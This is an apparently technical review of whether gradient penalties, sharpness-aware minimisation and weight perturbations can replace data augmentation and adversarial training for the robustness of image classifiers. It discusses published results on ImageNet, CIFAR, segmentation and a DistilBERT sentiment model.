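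The formula does explain why augmentation helps. Suppose the transformations form a group (any two can be combined, and each can be undone) and leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so that a mirrored photograph is exactly as likely as the original. Let $f$ be any quantity computed from a sample, such as the loss or its gradient, and let $\bar f$ be its average over the orbit. Then $f$ and $\bar f$ have the same mean, and

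$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)\big].$$

Augmentation removes the last term, the variation within orbits. This reduces random error without changing the training target, as adding samples would. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same decomposition to analyse networks trained with augmentation.

Chen and colleagues consider a list of 100 noisy numbers whose distribution stays the same when the list is reversed, a crude model of a symmetric face. The task is to estimate the mean of each number from a single observation of the list. Without augmentation, the squared error is about 1 per coordinate. Augmentation averages each coordinate with its mirror partner, which halves the error. Here, changing the fitting procedure to require symmetric means gives the identical estimate without augmentation.

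Data augmentation and a constraint on the parameters do not always give the same result. If only one parameter value is compatible with the symmetry, imposing the constraint gives exactly that value, while augmentation generally only reduces the error. Constraints would therefore often be attractive, but nobody knows in general how to describe the set of deep network weights compatible with every translation, rotation, scaling and colour shift, whereas it is easy to generate a rotated picture.

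When the symmetry is only approximate, augmentation introduces a bias. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9, and many objects rarely appear upside down in photographs. Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation can then hurt if the bias exceeds the reduction in variance. They also distinguish augmentation by symmetry from adding noise, which cannot leave the distribution exactly as it was. In the regression example, noise moved the solution away from the true slope, whereas averaging over an exact symmetry does not change the target.

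### From linear models to networks

A network's output $f(x)$ is not linear in its input, but near any particular input a Taylor expansion may be accurate enough. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the noise result in this way. For small noise, expanding to second order and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2 \approx \big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\Delta f(x),$$

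where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in each input coordinate. For a linear model the gradient is $w$ and the second derivatives are zero, which gives back the exact result.

The last term takes a lot of computation to differentiate and has no lower limit, so training could reduce the loss by driving it towards minus infinity. Bishop showed that one can leave it out. At the minimum, a flexible enough network outputs the average label for each input, up to an error of order $\sigma^2$. The difference $f(x)-y$ therefore averages to order $\sigma^2$, even though individual labels may be far from the output, and the whole term averages to order $\sigma^4$. This leaves a penalty on the squared gradient, which training can minimise directly without any noise. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop compared penalties with noise,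 early stopping and the choice of architecture, and recommended penalties for most practical applications.

The same reasoning covers small rotations and shifts. *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (Leen) writes $g(x;a)$ for the input transformed by a random amount $a$, such as an angle. With squared error, the loss on the transformed samples is exactly the original loss plus two terms. The first is the average of $\big(f(x) - f(g(x;a))\big)^2$, which penalises any change in the output. The second measures how errors in fitting the labels correlate with changes in the output, and it vanishes if the network ignores the transformation or outputs the average label for each input.

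For small $a$, the first term becomes the variance of $a$ times the squared rate at which the output changes as the image begins to rotate. Tangent prop, an earlier algorithm, uses this penalty. Here the variance of $a$ sets the penalty's coefficient, so random rotations with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, correspond to a coefficient of 0.01. Leen adds that the two methods are equivalent only in where the minimum lies. Training might reach it faster with one method than with the other.

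For an attacker, one step of the expansion gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(w;x+\delta,y) \approx L(w;x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(w;x,y)\|_* .$$

This is the linear result with the input gradient in place of $w$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries. In principle, one could replace the attacked images with this penalty.

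### Where the expansion breaks down

All these penalties depend on derivatives at the original input, so they can go wrong if the loss bends sharply nearby. Suppose the input gradient at some image is zero. The penalty is zero too, but if the loss has curvature $h$ in the attacker's direction, a perturbation $\delta$ in that direction still raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\|\delta\|^2$. A change that is invisible in each pixel may therefore be much too large for a first-order expansion to be accurate. For example, an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving each by 4/255 covers a straight-line distance of about 6, which raises the loss by about 18 times $h$.

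Large transformations cause a different problem, because linear extrapolation from a small change becomes inaccurate. If an image has a sharp vertical edge between a black area and a white one, shifting it by one pixel changes a single column from 0 to 255. Extrapolating linearly to a shift of ten pixels gives that column the impossible value 2,550, whereas a real shift would change ten columns to 255. Mirror images have no derivative to penalise, because a photograph can't be slightly flipped. One can penalise the difference between the network's outputs for a picture and its mirror image, but that requires running the network on the mirror image, which is an extra sample.

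Finally, transforming a sample may change its label. An engineer can turn a 6 upside down and add it to the training set as a 9, but a penalty that keeps the output constant under rotation would push the model to classify it as a 6. The theory applies even less to newly collected photographs, because they need not be small changes to any existing sample.

### Testing the penalty against adversarial training

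Penalties on input gradients are older than attacks on neural networks. In the early 1990s Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which trains with such a penalty, to improve accuracy on new inputs. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Researchers later tried the method as a defence against attacks, with limited or inconclusive results on large datasets.

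Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results on ImageNet. They minimised

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},\quad s = 0.225,$$

where $s$ converts the budget into the units of the network's rescaled inputs. Relative to the loss, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the first-order expansion implies. The network was a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier. For comparison, they trained the same network on images attacked with three steps of PGD, and started both runs from the same kind of pre-trained network. The table gives accuracy in percent, on clean images and under AutoAttack with three budgets.

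| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute, though it still used two and a half times as much compute as ordinary training. The gap in robust accuracy almost closes at small perturbation budgets, as expected of a first-order approximation. Part of that may be an artefact, since the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, and training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better at those smaller budgets. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76%.

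A loss that shrinks input gradients could easily cause gradient masking, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks increased their success by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks to the set increased it by 0.08. Images made to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the penalised one less often than images made to fool it directly. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Together with the results of AutoAttack's gradient-free search, these checks are good evidence that the robustness is real.

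The remaining gap seems to come from curvature. At clean images, the two robust networks have almost the same average gradient and curvature. As the input moves in the attacker's direction, the penalised network's curvature rises much more sharply than the adversarially trained network's, and its loss and gradient also rise faster. The penalty was applied at the training images, so it flattened the loss there more than at the points around them. Training on attacked images directly constrains the loss at those surrounding points.

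The activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input, matters even more. The common choice, ReLU, outputs $\max(0,z)$ and has a kink at zero, while GELU and SiLU are smooth curves of similar shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each function, using the same recipe each time. With the penalty, robust accuracy was 6.82% for ReLU, 30.00% for GELU and 30.58% for SiLU. With adversarial training, it was 31.60%, 32.64% and 33.40%. The ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy under the penalty, ending at 16.94%.

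Training with the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient. In a ReLU network, that gradient jumps whenever an input crosses a kink, and the derivatives used by gradient descent don't reflect these jumps. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and a very small learning rate at the start. Earlier failures may therefore have been due more to the networks and optimisers of the time than to the idea of a penalty.

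Two training methods that are equivalent to first order can still produce very different networks, as a comparison with FGSM, the one-step attack, shows. FGSM moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, which to first order raises the loss by the penalty term, so training with the penalty approximates training on FGSM images. The two methods gave similar networks at first, but in a long run the FGSM network collapsed. At one point it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network did not collapse, so the penalty worked better here than the FGSM images it approximates, although worse than samples from a stronger attack.

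On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the adversarially trained network is a poor benchmark. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a different architecture, has higher clean and robust accuracy. The ImageNet comparison deserves more weight because it used a much stronger training recipe.

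Even there, the penalty replaced only the attacked images. Both runs kept RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image transformations, mixup, which blends pairs of images, and random erasing, which removes parts of an image. The experiment therefore does not show whether a gradient penalty could replace any of these.

### Where the information comes from

There is also a general argument that changes to the optimisation cannot replace some extra samples. A flipped photograph with its original label adds the information that left and right do not matter for this task. If all the cars in a training set face left, nothing in the set shows that a car facing right is still a car, and a generic optimiser cannot supply that information, however well it minimises the loss.

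Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) make a version of this argument precise in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* They call a learning algorithm orthogonal-equivariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. The rotation applies to the whole space of pixel values, not to the picture itself, so it mixes every pixel with every other and turns a photograph into something like static. Such an algorithm has no built-in preference for the original pixels over any rotated set of coordinates, which is different from learning to ignore rotations.

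Many standard methods have this property when they train a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. If the inputs are rotated, rotating the first layer's weights to match gives the same outputs. Random Gaussian starting weights are equally likely before and after the rotation, and gradient descent preserves the match at each step. This remains true with momentum, any learning rate schedule and a penalty on the squared weights.

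Orthogonal equivariance can limit what an algorithm learns, as a small example shows. Each input has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that pixel. An orthogonal-equivariant algorithm can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If the new input's non-zero pixel was zero in every training sample, all those inner products are zero whichever label is correct, so the algorithm can only guess. With fewer than $d/2$ samples, this happens at least half the time, so the error is at least one quarter.

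Extra samples solve the problem. If we add copies of a single training input with label $+1$, shifted to every position, the copies sum to a vector of ones, and a classifier with this vector as its weights is right on every input. The algorithm still treats all rotations of the data alike, but the data now show that position does not matter.

The main theorem concerns a less artificial task, in which the inputs have $2d$ Gaussian coordinates and the label indicates which half of them has the larger sum of squares. Li and colleagues proved that every orthogonal-equivariant algorithm needs on the order of $d^2$ samples to bring the error below a fixed constant, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on $d$. Adjusting the learning rate, momentum, width or depth does not avoid the $d^2$ bound, because an algorithm with no preferred coordinates has to be able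 to learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Rotations of $d$-dimensional space have $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and each label supplies at most one bit of information about them.

Changing the optimiser can help a little. Adam is not orthogonal-equivariant, because it scales each weight separately, but it still treats all orderings of the pixels alike. Li and colleagues consider the task of telling two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them. Algorithms that treat all pixel orderings alike need at least $d/10$ samples to reduce the expected error to one quarter. A two-layer convolutional network that fits nine samples makes no errors with probability above 99%, whatever the size of the image.

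These results concern ordinary accuracy, not brittleness, and few people now classify photographs with fully connected networks. They also support the main reply to the argument, which is that the network needs the information but doesn't have to get it from extra samples. The convolutional network did better without any because its architecture applies the same small filter at every position, which builds in the fact that position matters little. Leen lists shared weights, transformed samples and a penalty as three routes to the same invariance.

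A penalty can encode quite specific knowledge. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network to concentrate the gradient of a class score along the edges in the picture, which standard filters can locate, without penalising the size of the input gradients. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.02%, compared with zero for ordinary training. The penalty encoded roughly the fact that outlines in photographs are more informative than flat areas, and this alone gave over 60% of the robustness of adversarial training.

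For attacks with a fixed budget, extra samples provide no more information than a changed loss. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty both use the fact that changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ in a given norm should not alter the answer. The 4.5-point gap between them on ImageNet therefore reflects a poorer approximation, not missing information.

Flips and large rotations are harder to express without samples. Convolution handles shifts approximately but not rotations, and Chen and colleagues point out that each new symmetry requires a newly designed architecture. Researchers have built reflections and quarter turns into networks, but a typical augmentation recipe also changes scale, colour and contrast. Augmentation needs only a program that can produce the altered picture.

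Architecture and penalties can also only encode facts that somebody already knows. If nobody knows the relevant one, such as how long patients stay infectious in the epidemic example, someone has to collect the data.

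## Can perturbing the weights replace adversarial examples?

The gradient penalty on ImageNet needed no attacked images, but it still used the derivative of the loss with respect to each image. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs only the weights, not the inputs. It was designed to improve clean accuracy. If it also protected networks against attacks, it would do so through a change to the training procedure that takes little compute and doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

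SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\Delta).$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest allowed change to the weights, measured as a straight-line distance over all of them. The inner problem is again too hard to solve exactly, so SAM approximates it with one step. Each update has two parts.

1. Compute the batch gradient $g=\nabla_w L(w)$ and move to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$, where the loss is highest to first order.
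2. Compute the gradient at that point, go back to $w$, and use the new gradient for an ordinary update: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L\big(w+\rho\,g/\|g\|\big)$.

A SAM update takes two gradient computations, compared with eleven for adversarial training with ten steps of PGD. To first order, SAM minimises $L+\rho\|\nabla_w L\|$, which is the gradient penalty with the gradient taken with respect to the weights instead of the input.

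### The duality argument

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that the two methods are dual and that SAM can sometimes replace adversarial training. They start from a single linear layer, which turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. Changing the weights by $\Delta$ gives $(W+\Delta)x = Wx+\Delta x$, and changing the input by $\delta$ gives $W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta$. In both cases the later layers receive a disturbed version of $Wx$, so a network that tolerates changes to its weights may also tolerate changes to its input.

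For one sample $x$ and one layer with weights $W$, the weight change $\Delta = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ has exactly the same effect as the attack $\delta$. Its size is $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. If $x$ has length 10, $W$ stretches vectors by at most a factor of 2, and attacks have length at most 0.5, then weight changes of size at most 0.1 can reproduce every possible attack. A network whose loss stayed low under all of these weight changes would be robust on that sample.

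To estimate how much protection SAM gives, Zhang and colleagues analyse a small model with one robust feature and $d$ fragile ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and they assume the attacker cannot affect it. Each fragile feature is Gaussian with mean $\mu y$ and variance 1, and an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift its mean to $(\mu-\varepsilon)y$. The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the features. We can give every fragile feature a weight of 1 and ask how large the robust feature's weight, $w_1$, should be.

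The most accurate classifier weighs each feature by the evidence it provides. The robust feature contributes log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a fragile feature with value $x_j$ contributes $2\mu x_j$. Dividing by $2\mu$ gives $w_1$, and dividing by $d$ gives the robust feature's weight relative to all the fragile ones together:

$$W_{\text{standard}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2d\mu}, \qquad W_{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2d(\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

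With $p=0.9$, $d=10$, $\mu=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.15$, these relative weights are 0.366 and 0.732. Adversarial training doubles the relative weight because the attack halves the evidence in the fragile features. In this example, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy from 92.6% to 90.8% and raises accuracy under attack from 87.9% to 90.1%.

SAM also increases the robust feature's weight, but only slightly. Accuracy falls a little more slowly when $w_1$ is too large than when it is too small, so a weight that may be perturbed is safest just above the optimum. Zhang and colleagues give the approximation $W_{\text{SAM}}\approx W_{\text{standard}}\,(1+\tfrac23\rho^2)$, which is about 0.372 for $\rho=0.15$. This is too high because their proof drops a factor of $1/(2d)$ from an exponent. With the factor restored, the relative increase is $\rho^2/(3d)$ and the weight is 0.3665, which leaves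 both accuracies unchanged to one decimal place.

The theorem that SAM favours the robust feature still holds after the correction, but the effect is very small. SAM would have to perturb $w_1$ by about 5.8 to reach the weight of 0.732 that adversarial training gives, which is more than the standard value of $w_1$ itself, 3.66. The proof perturbs only this weight, whereas real SAM perturbs all of them, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a deep network.

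### Results on images

The effect is larger in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and tested it with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 76.5 | 11.4 |
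| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=16/255$ | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=128/255$ | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM improved both kinds of accuracy. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients. SAM with $\rho=0.4$ gained 14 points over SGD. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the larger rise over Adam, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but Adam is a weak baseline here.

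They recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, noting that adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy. But much of that reduction comes from training against attacks far stronger than the ones in the test. The lightest adversarial training in the table gave clean accuracy 2.2 points below SGD and 4.4 points below SAM with $\rho=0.4$, but it classified more than twice as many attacked images correctly as that SAM network. So SAM is the better choice only for someone who cannot give up even a few points of clean accuracy or lacks the extra computation that adversarial training needs.

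On CIFAR-10, at the same budget, SGD reached 94.5% clean and 31.7% robust accuracy, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ reached 94.7% and 51.8%, and $\ell_2$ adversarial training reached 89.2% and 84.8%. Small differences between these figures deserve little weight, since the paper reports both 47.8% and 57.8% robust accuracy for the same setting with $\rho=0.3$. SAM's benefit also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10 with small budgets, SAM raised robust accuracy from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider residual network and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer, while adversarial training reached 79.7% and 51.9% respectively.

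SAM came closest to adversarial training in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and is scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On a dataset of outdoor scenes attacked at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, ordinary training scored 57.3, the best SAM run 58.7 and the best adversarial training 59.0. On clean images, SAM scored about five points higher than the adversarially trained network. But ordinary training was already fairly robust on that dataset. On another dataset, where it was not, ordinary training scored 37.7 under attack, SAM 40.4 and $\ell_2$ adversarial training 56.9.

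### Larger attacks

All these budgets are small. An $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255. SAM's robust accuracy drops sharply at a slightly larger budget in an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023). On CIFAR-100, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ had a robust accuracy of 28.3% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 and 6.5% at 2/255. Ordinary training fell from 13.6% to 1.7%, and a network adversarially trained at 2/255 fell from 60.3% to 50.6%.

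There seems to be no published measurement of SAM alone at 8/255. The drop from 28.3% to 6.5% when the budget doubled suggests that the result would be close to zero. Wei and colleagues treat adversarial training as an upper bound for SAM. There is therefore no evidence that SAM can replace attacked images at the budgets researchers normally use to compare defences.

### Results on text

Attacks on text replace words, so perturbation budgets in pixels do not apply. Zhang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They attacked it with two searches for word substitutions, a particle swarm and a genetic algorithm, and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

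| Training | Clean accuracy | Particle swarm succeeds | Genetic algorithm succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| With particle-swarm examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| With genetic-algorithm examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |
| With examples from a third attack | 83.6 | 21.1 | 72.9 |

SAM did nearly as well against each attack as a model trained on examples of that attack, and it did not share those models' weakness against the other attack. This is SAM's best result as a replacement for extra samples, but it is partly due to a weak alternative, because Zhang and colleagues added attacked reviews to the training set instead of computing new attacks at every step. The genetic algorithm still defeated the SAM model three times out of four.

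### One perturbation for a whole batch

The exact link for a linear layer chooses a weight change for one sample. In practice, SAM computes one weight change for the whole batch, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for every input. The shared version is never stricter, since

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}L(w+\Delta;x_i,y_i)\;\le\;\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\rho}L(w+\Delta_i;x_i,y_i),$$

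and it can be much weaker. To first order, the shared perturbation penalises the length of the average gradient, while separate perturbations penalise the average length. If two samples have the gradients $3$ and $-3$ with respect to some weight, the average gradient is zero and the shared penalty disappears. Separate perturbations would give a penalty of $3\rho$.

If a weight change imitates an attack on one image in a batch of 128 and doesn't affect the others, the average loss rises by only 1/128 of the increase in that image's loss. SAM's search for the worst direction will therefore probably find a different one. To imitate attacks on all 128 images, a shared change to a linear layer has to be about $\sqrt{128}\approx 11$ times as large as a change for one image, even if the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length. If two images are nearly alike and the attacks push them in different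 directions, the change must be even larger.

The toy model shows the same difference. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with a separate maximum for each sample, but their proof uses one perturbation for the entire distribution. If $w_1$ can change by up to 0.15 separately for each sample, every sample's margin falls by 0.15, and the optimal relative weight becomes $\ln 9/\big(2d(\mu-\rho/d)\big)\approx 0.385$. The increase over standard training is about 70 times as large as with a shared perturbation, but still far smaller than with adversarial training.

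Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define a range of measures between these extremes. Their $m$-sharpness divides the data into groups of $m$ samples, finds the worst weight change for each group and averages the results. With $m=1$, every sample gets its own perturbation. Training this way would require 128 sets of perturbed weights for a batch of 128 images, and SAM would lose most of its computational advantage over adversarial training.

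### From augmented samples to flat weights

A more general version of the duality covers ordinary data augmentation and deep networks. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) ask which weight changes have the same effect on a network's output as a given change to the input. Let $J_x$ and $J_w$ be the matrices of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input and the weights. To first order, the two changes have the same effect when

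$$J_x\,\delta = J_w\,\Delta .$$

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Write $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest. For any weight change $\Delta$, some input change of length at most $\|\Delta\|\,\sigma_{\max}(J_w)/\sigma_{\min}(J_x)$ has the same effect. So if training keeps the loss low everywhere within a distance $r$ of each sample, the loss also stays low for every weight change up to

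$$r\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\max}(J_w)} .$$

This is why they expect augmentation to produce flat minima. A second theorem proves that the least flat solution that fits the augmented data perfectly is at least as flat as the least flat one that fits the original data. It does not compare the solutions that an optimiser would reach. A third theorem bounds the loss on a shifted distribution, and the bound is tighter for flatter solutions. But the bound includes the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. This term approaches its maximum of 1 when attacked images are almost completely distinguishable from clean ones, which can happen however small the perturbation is. The bound is then uninformative about error rates.

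Replacing extra samples requires the opposite implication, that a model whose loss is flat in the weights is robust to input changes. Yoo and Yoon also show that if the loss is low for every weight change up to $R$, it is low for input changes up to $R\,\sigma_{\min}(J_w)/\sigma_{\max}(J_x)$. Both implications depend on three premises.

The first-order expansion is exact for models that are linear in both inputs and weights, and Yoo and Yoon also appeal to theories in which very wide networks behave almost linearly during training. But curvature is probably why the gradient penalty did worse than adversarial training on ImageNet, even with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

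The singular values must also not be close to zero, or the guaranteed distances become negligible. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured singular values from 0.20 to 13.48 for $J_x$ and from 4.55 to 52.56 for $J_w$, and concluded that the bounds are not loose. But the largest value for $J_w$ is about 263 times the smallest for $J_x$, so an augmentation that filled a ball of radius 0.5 around every image would guarantee flatness only for weight changes up to about 0.002.

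The opposite direction looks better, with a ratio of $4.55/13.48\approx0.34$. A network whose loss was low for every weight change up to 0.4 would then withstand $\ell_2$ perturbations of about 0.135, or 34/255. Zhang and colleagues used SAM with $\rho=0.4$ on the same dataset, and an attack with a slightly smaller budget made the network misclassify two thirds of the images it had classified correctly. This comparison is rough because it combines measurements from different networks, but it suggests that either the expansion fails or SAM does not keep the loss low on every image throughout the ball. The second explanation is likely because SAM shares each weight perturbation across several images.

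Finally, the augmented samples must have a positive probability of falling anywhere in a small ball around the original. Yoo and Yoon checked this by measuring distances. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of the images from AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a picture, were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 3.8% for RandAugment and 0.12% for PixMix, which mixes in other pictures. But samples can be close to the original without filling the ball. A few adjustable transformations produce only a thin surface in a space of 3,072 pixel values, and most directions available to an attacker lie off that surface. Almost all the nearby PixMix samples were within 0.01 of the original, so they were probably unaltered copies. On ImageNet, the shortest distance in the comparison was 20, whereas an attack of 4/255 covers a distance of about 6.

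The density of nearby samples did not reliably predict robustness either. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the error was 77.7% with ordinary training, 70.7% with AugMix and 65.2% with PixMix, even though PixMix had far fewer nearby samples than AugMix.

### Flatness without robustness

The same experiments show that training can reach a flatter minimum without making the network robust to attacks of the usual size. One of Yoo and Yoon's measures averages the loss over random weight changes, so lower values mean a flatter minimum. On CIFAR-10, PixMix reduced this measure from 1.01 to 0.37, but its error under seven steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 was 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training. All five augmentations in the study had errors above 99% under this attack.

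By contrast, adversarial training with FGSM made the network sharper than ordinary training in five of six comparisons (three measures on each of two datasets), but reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 94.6%. Adding AugMix made that network flatter again and raised the error to 98.4%. This is a weak test of adversarial training because FGSM is a poor attack to train against, but flatness and robustness did move in opposite directions.

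Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, found a reason for the mismatch by measuring sharpness at each step of an attack. They looked at the weights $w$ of the last layer. For the cross-entropy loss, with predicted probabilities $p_j$ and a vector $\phi$ of inputs to that layer, their measure is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

During a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, sharpness rose until about the point where the predicted label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images into a flat region where the network was confidently wrong.

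The formula explains this, because the sum depends on the network's confidence but not on whether its prediction is correct. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 at the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, whichever class is correct. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern, but only under stronger attacks, and they were sharper than ordinary networks around images from the training distribution. The pattern was less clear in language models, where attacks on the prompt often stopped before reaching a flat region.

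In a later paper, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how much protection flatness can give. They rewrite an attack on the input as a change to the last layer's weights, as in the duality argument, and expand the loss around a minimum. If the attacker's change has length at most $\delta$, the loss rises by no more than

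$$\frac{\delta^2 C^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3\,k\,m\,C^6}{24\,r^3},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of features entering the last layer, $r$ the smallest length of that feature vector, and $C$ the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. Flatness reduces $\kappa$, and with it the first term, but leaves the second as it was. Even with $\kappa=0$, the guaranteed distance shrinks in proportion to $1/C^2$, so flat last-layer weights offer little protection if the earlier layers magnify small input changes.

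They also made networks flatter without any training, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant of up to 50. Like the rescaling of logits that masks gradients, this changes the network's confidence but none of its decisions, so true robust accuracy stays the same. Under a very weak attack, the rescaled networks' loss stayed almost flat for longer and then rose sharply. Networks with lower sharpness at the clean image had wider flat regions, so flatness gave some local protection, but the regions were too narrow to prevent the label from changing. A flatness measure that improves with confidence therefore cannot show that a change to the training procedure has made a network robust.

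Even after correcting for confidence, flatness is not a general sign of robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the sharpness of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They scaled each weight's allowed change to the weight's own size, as the adaptive variant of SAM does, and repeated the measurements with normalised logits. Sharpness had almost no correlation with test error, or a negative one, and the sharper networks often did better on shifted versions of the test set. These results undermine the assumption that anything that flattens the loss will help on altered inputs. However, the study did not test attacks, and a poor correlation across many training recipes does not rule out a benefit from SAM within one recipe.

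Flatness predicts robustness much better when measured on attacked images. Across a range of adversarially trained networks, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a correlation of 0.85 between robustness and the flatness of the loss on attacked images. SAM alone does not optimise for this kind of flatness, because it trains without attacked images. Perturbing the weights during adversarial training does, but that method still trains on them.

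## Can weight noise replace augmented images against everyday corruptions?

Weight perturbations are more likely to work against common corruptions than against attacks, because corruptions aren't chosen to do the most damage. The data augmentation they would replace takes much less computation than adversarial training, and it can even improve clean accuracy.

### What augmented images achieve

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known methods of this kind, alters each training image in three steps.

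1. Apply one to three random operations in sequence, such as a rotation or a shift. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend that image with the original, again in a random proportion.

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and the blending keeps the result close to the original. The program makes two such images for each original, and training minimises

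$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2),$$

where $p_0$ is the network's vector of class probabilities for the original image and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those for the altered ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three vectors are from their average, and it is zero when they are identical. The label appears only in the first term, so the altered images teach the network only that its output should stay the same. The loss has changed, but it still requires extra samples.

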